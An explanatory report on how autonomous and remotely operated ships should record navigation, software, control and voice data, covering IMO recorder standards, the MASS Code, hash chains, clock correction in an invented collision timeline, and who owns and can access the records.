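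Normally an investigator connects a laptop to the long-term memory and downloads the data from around the time of the accident. If the ship has sunk, the floating capsule transmits signals to guide searchers. It preserves its data for at least six months, and the fixed capsule does so for at least two years. If nobody can easily reach the recorder, the flag state and other states with a substantial interest should weigh the cost of recovery against the value of the evidence, according to IMO's *Guidelines on Voyage Data Recorder (VDR) Ownership and Recovery* (2002).

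### What the recorder misses

Suppose the remote operator has control in the crewed version of the crossing, believes the radio promise and holds the ship's course until it is too late. The recorder should show that a station other than the bridge was steering and that the rudder did not move. It would contain the officer's objections, but it would contain the operator's replies only if they came by VHF or over a loudspeaker near a microphone. The standard does not list the screens or conversations in a ROC, or the manoeuvres that software proposes, as data to record.

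If a ship loses power, the standard requires only the bridge audio recording to continue, for two hours on a reserve battery. This preserves the voices of a crew dealing with the emergency. On an uncrewed ship, the recorder could capture two hours of silence from an empty bridge and miss the software's last decisions, so the battery should power the software's log too.

Governments may revise the standard. After the container ship *Dali* brought down a bridge in Baltimore in 2024, the NTSB (2025) listed inadequate standards for manufacturers' recorder software as a safety issue. The United States raised possible improvements at an IMO sub-committee in June 2026. The sub-committee was supportive but only invited proposals for new work, according to ABS's *NCSR 13 Brief* (2026). ABS thinks future amendments could affect what recorders store and for how long, but does not mention ROCs.

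Owners can already record more than the 2012 standard lists, because it lets a recorder store extra items if they do not compromise the listed ones. The recorder already keeps the type and version of each sensor, so adding the version of the collision-avoidance software would be a small change.

### What the MASS Code recommends

In section 9.10 of Part II, IMO recommends that a ship's systems log data for analysing performance, failures and incidents, and keep it for at least 30 days. The log should be detailed enough to "restore a complete record of the MASS operations", including remote operation and automated decision-making where they apply. The ship should be able to protect the data during an incident and retrieve it afterwards. The flag state and other marine investigation authorities should get the data on request. The SOLAS rule on voyage data recorders should apply to all MASS.

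Paragraph 18.2.2 of Part III recommends "reliable and tamper-proof storage" for the data and information that the ROC uses, produces, sends or receives. This clearly includes the operator's orders and the data behind the operator's screen. The better reading also includes talk in the control room, because the paragraph recommends considering the SOLAS requirements for voyage data recorders, which record voices on the bridge. But a ROC could argue that "data and information" means only what passes through its computers.

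The Code covers timekeeping only in its recorder rules. The ship's recorder should take Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) from an outside source and record when it has to use its internal clock instead. The ROC only has to "consider" those rules. The Code does not recommend that the ship and the ROC share a clock or that either measure its clock's error, and nobody has to check that the two clocks agree.

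The Code does not mention rejected advice either. A complete record of an automated decision should arguably include the manoeuvres the software proposed and a person declined. But the log only needs "appropriate detail", which a Company could take to mean only the manoeuvre the ship carried out. The Company could even more easily leave out a spoken warning that somebody ignored.

An earlier draft of the MASS Code had separate provisions for recording when the navigation system acted and when the ship entered a fallback response. The fallback records were to be stored on board and at the ROC, as appropriate. In *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and IACS proposed deleting these provisions because they thought other parts of the draft covered them. They also suggested giving port and coastal states access to the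 logs. The adopted Code includes neither the separate provisions nor the wider access.

The limit on who can access the data matters less after a collision, because a coastal state's accident investigators still count as marine investigation authorities. But a port inspector examining an override that ended safely may have no right to the data under the Code.

### What a usable record would contain

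The last column of this table is a proposal for the example crossing. The other columns summarise IMO's texts.

| Item | Ship's recorder (2012 standard) | MASS Code (non-mandatory) | Proposed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | UTC from an outside source | No common clock | UTC at both ends, with the measured error |
| What people saw | Radar and chart displays on the bridge | ROC data in general | Every navigation screen, on board and ashore |
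| Software | Not listed | Automated decision-making | Version, settings, proposed manoeuvre and main alternatives |
| Orders | Rudder and engine orders | Remote operation in general | Also refused orders and requests |
| Control | Station in use | Both ends should display the location | Also the person at the controls and each transfer |
| Data link | Not listed | Someone should monitor its performance | Delay and interruptions |
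| Alerts | Mandatory bridge alarms | No separate logging provision | When each station showed an alert, and who acknowledged it |
| Voice | Bridge and VHF | Not mentioned explicitly | Also each ROC console and the ship-to-shore line |

The record has to include what each party saw because the bridge and the ROC may see different things. When the data link loses capacity, IMO recommends sending high-priority data first. The ship's log could therefore contain a camera image of the fishing boat that never reached the remote operator. An investigator with only the ship's log might conclude that the operator ignored the boat.

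The control system can log a refusal automatically, and the voice recording can capture the reasons, so nobody should have to type an explanation with 40 seconds left to agree on a turn.

Storing the software's proposals should not be difficult. A planner that recalculates every five seconds runs 518,400 times in 30 days. Even if each proposal took up 100 kilobytes, the total would be about 52 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory card. Screen recordings would take far more space.

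Comparable proposals exist for cars. *In-vehicle data recording, storage and access management in autonomous vehicles* (2018) predicted that automated vehicles would record much, if not all, of their internal and external communications because storage had become cheap. It also called for protection against tampering and secure identification of each data source.

### How chained hashes reveal a change

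Tamper-proof storage is hard to achieve because whoever runs it can usually get into it. Making any change obvious is more realistic. IMO does not prescribe a method for MASS, but a chain of hashes is one option.

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. In a hash chain, each new code also depends on the previous one. The following toy version starts with the code 1. For each entry, it multiplies the previous code by 7, adds a number that stands for the entry, and keeps the last two digits.

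| Entry | Number | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer asks for control | 40 | 47 | 47 |
| The remote operator refuses | 15, later changed to 16 | 44 | 45 |
| The master orders a turn | 62 | 70 | 77 |

Suppose someone in the ROC later changes "refuses" to "does not answer", which turns 15 into 16. This changes that entry's code and the code after it. If the ROC had already sent the last code, 70, to the flag state, the altered log would produce 77, and the mismatch would reveal the change.

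A forger can easily find a false entry that matches a two-digit code, but real hashes are so long that this is practically impossible. But someone who controls the entire log can recalculate the whole chain after changing an entry. The ship and the ROC should therefore exchange their latest codes every minute or so and send copies to someone independent, such as the flag state. While the link is down, each can continue its own chain, but entries from that period are harder for an outsider to check.

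A chain can't show that an entry was true when the system made it, or that the system recorded everything. If the system recorded the wrong time, the chain preserves that error.

### The same crossing on two clocks

In this invented timeline of the crewed version, the ships will collide at 10:18:00 if neither manoeuvres, so they are 3 miles apart at 10:09:00. The master has reached the bridge, and the ROC has control. The software needs a person's consent to slow the ship. Messages take two seconds each way. The ship and its software share an accurate clock, but the ROC's clock is 20 seconds slow.

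Suppose that investigators first receive only three entries:

- 10:09:10, ROC log: the remote operator orders the ship to hold its course.
- 10:09:20, ship's log: the master orders a turn to starboard.
- 10:09:22, ship's log: the bridge takes control.

The full logs, with the ROC's times corrected, contradict the apparent order of events, in which the operator made a decision while in control and the master overruled it ten seconds later.

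| Event | Log | Time as logged | Corrected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software proposes slowing down | Software | 10:09:00 | 10:09:00 |
| The remote operator declines the proposal | ROC | 10:08:46 | 10:09:06 |
| The master orders a turn to starboard | Ship | 10:09:20 | 10:09:20 |
| The bridge takes control | Ship | 10:09:22 | 10:09:22 |
| The ROC's screen shows that the bridge has control | ROC | 10:09:04 | 10:09:24 |
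| The officer puts the rudder to starboard | Ship | 10:09:25 | 10:09:25 |
| The remote operator orders the ship to hold its course | ROC | 10:09:10 | 10:09:30 |
| The ship's control system rejects that order | Ship | 10:09:32 | 10:09:32 |

Even without the correction, the full logs show that a clock is wrong. According to the logged times, the operator declined the software's proposal 14 seconds before the software made it, and the ROC's screen showed the bridge in control 18 seconds before the bridge took control. A log that left out rejected proposals and screen changes would have contained neither clue.

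To measure the error, investigators can use a routine test message. The ship sends one at 10:08:00 by its own clock. The ROC receives it at 10:07:42 by the ROC's clock and answers at 10:07:43. The answer reaches the ship at 10:08:05. On the outward trip, the ROC's clock appears to be 18 seconds behind, and on the return trip 22 seconds behind. The link's delay makes one figure too small and the other too large, so the average removes it:

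ROC clock error = (−18 − 22) / 2 = −20 seconds

The exchange took five seconds. The ROC spent one of those preparing its answer, so the message and the answer spent four seconds in transit altogether. If nearly all of that delay was in one direction, the estimate could be wrong by up to two seconds. Investigators should therefore add 20 seconds, give or take two, to every time in the ROC's log.

With the correction, the operator's order comes eight seconds after the bridge took control, well outside the two-second margin, so the operator was trying to reverse the master's turn. If the ship had obeyed, the operator would have restricted the master's decision, which regulation 34-1 of SOLAS forbids.

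The record also supports a possible defence for the operator, who may not have noticed the change of control because the ROC's screen had shown it for only six seconds. That interval is measured between two entries timed by the ROC's clock, so it does not depend on the correction. A voice recording from the ROC could show whether the operator heard the master say "I have control".

The same timeline helps answer da Luz's question of whether intervention was realistically possible. A 60-degree turn would achieve a one-mile miss only if the order reached the rudder by about 10:09:36. The officer moved the rudder 11 seconds before that, so the master had time to intervene, though not much.

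### Saving the data before new data replaces it

After an accident, someone has to save the data before the recorder overwrites it. IMO's 2002 guidelines make the shipowner responsible for this, through standing orders on board, because an investigator is unlikely to arrive soon enough. A master who has to abandon ship should save the data first if time and other duties allow.

Flag states add their own instructions. The Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore (MPA, 2024) requires those responsible to preserve recorder data as soon as possible after a casualty and to give the MPA a copy. The Isle of Man Ship Registry (2023) recommends displaying a ship-specific procedure near the recorder, where the crew can find it in an emergency.

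Even so, some masters have failed to save the data or to recognise when it would be valuable, according to Maritime Professional's *London P&I Club Warns on Failure to Preserve VDR Data* (2014). The club was particularly concerned about recordings of voices on the bridge and on VHF, which can help an owner defend a claim. Its warning gives examples but no failure rate, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

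Because an uncrewed ship has nobody on board to save its data manually, the ship and the ROC should each save their data automatically after a collision, an emergency alarm or a refused request for control. The saved period should begin well before the event, so that it includes the radio call and the first disagreement.

Near-miss records need to be kept for more than 30 days, because a surveyor who visits once a year could otherwise see the details of only the last month. The Company should keep a short list of every override and refused request for at least a year, and the full data for the most serious ones.

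### Who owns the data and who can get it

Under the 2002 guidelines, the shipowner always owns the recorder and its information. During an investigation, the investigator has custody of the original and arranges the download, but must give the owner a copy at an early stage. The MASS Code cites these guidelines in a footnote, but neither text specifies who owns the ROC's records when a separate company runs the ROC. The shipowner's contract with that company should give the shipowner a right to copy the records and require the company to keep the originals for the investigator.

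If the ROC is abroad, the flag state could wait more than 30 days to get its records through the host country, even if the two states have an agreement. It would be safer for the ROC to send the flag state a copy automatically after an incident.

A software supplier may object that the logs reveal trade secrets. Under the existing recorder rules, the shipowner should provide the instructions needed to decode the data, and if a manufacturer uses its own format, the recorder should come with software that converts the data to an open format. Similarly, a supplier could give investigators a working copy of the planner without publishing its source code. Investigators could then run it on the recorded sensor data and check whether it again proposes slowing down. The MASS Code recommends that software be auditable, but does not address trade secrets.

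Voice recordings also raise privacy concerns. Microphones already record bridge crews, but a microphone in a ROC could pick up discussions about other owners' ships. Recording each console on a separate channel would help, as would releasing only the minutes around an incident. The 2018 proposal for cars includes managed access and searches that protect privacy. A ROC would also have to follow the privacy and employment laws of the country it is in.

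### Safety investigations and courts

A safety investigation looks for the causes of an accident, and IMO's 2012 standard gives this as the purpose of recorder data. A court decides who should pay or whether someone committed a crime. Both can use the same recording, but people may speak less freely to an investigator if they expect a prosecution.

WorkBoat's *NTSB calls for AIS data recorders for USCG cutters* describes a collision involving the US Coast Guard cutter *Winslow Griesser*. Three senior crew members later declined interviews on legal advice, and the cutter had no voyage data recorder, which could have supplied some of the missing information.

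Under the guidelines, access to a recording beyond the investigator's original and the owner's copy depends on the domestic law of the flag state, the coastal state and other interested states, and on IMO's code for casualty investigations. A recording might therefore be available to a court in one country but not in another. The U.S. Code's *Investigating Marine Casualties* chapter has one section on "information barred in legal proceedings" and another on access to voyage data recorders.

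The guidelines do not guarantee the master or the remote operator a copy of the recordings, although either could be prosecuted and the owner's interests may differ from theirs. Their employment contracts should therefore entitle them to the recordings of their own decisions.

A court may also need more certainty about the clocks than a safety investigator does. If the master's takeover and the operator's order had been one second apart, the two-second margin would have made it impossible to tell which came first. An investigator could still recommend a clearer handover procedure, but a prosecutor could not prove from those times alone that the operator acted second.
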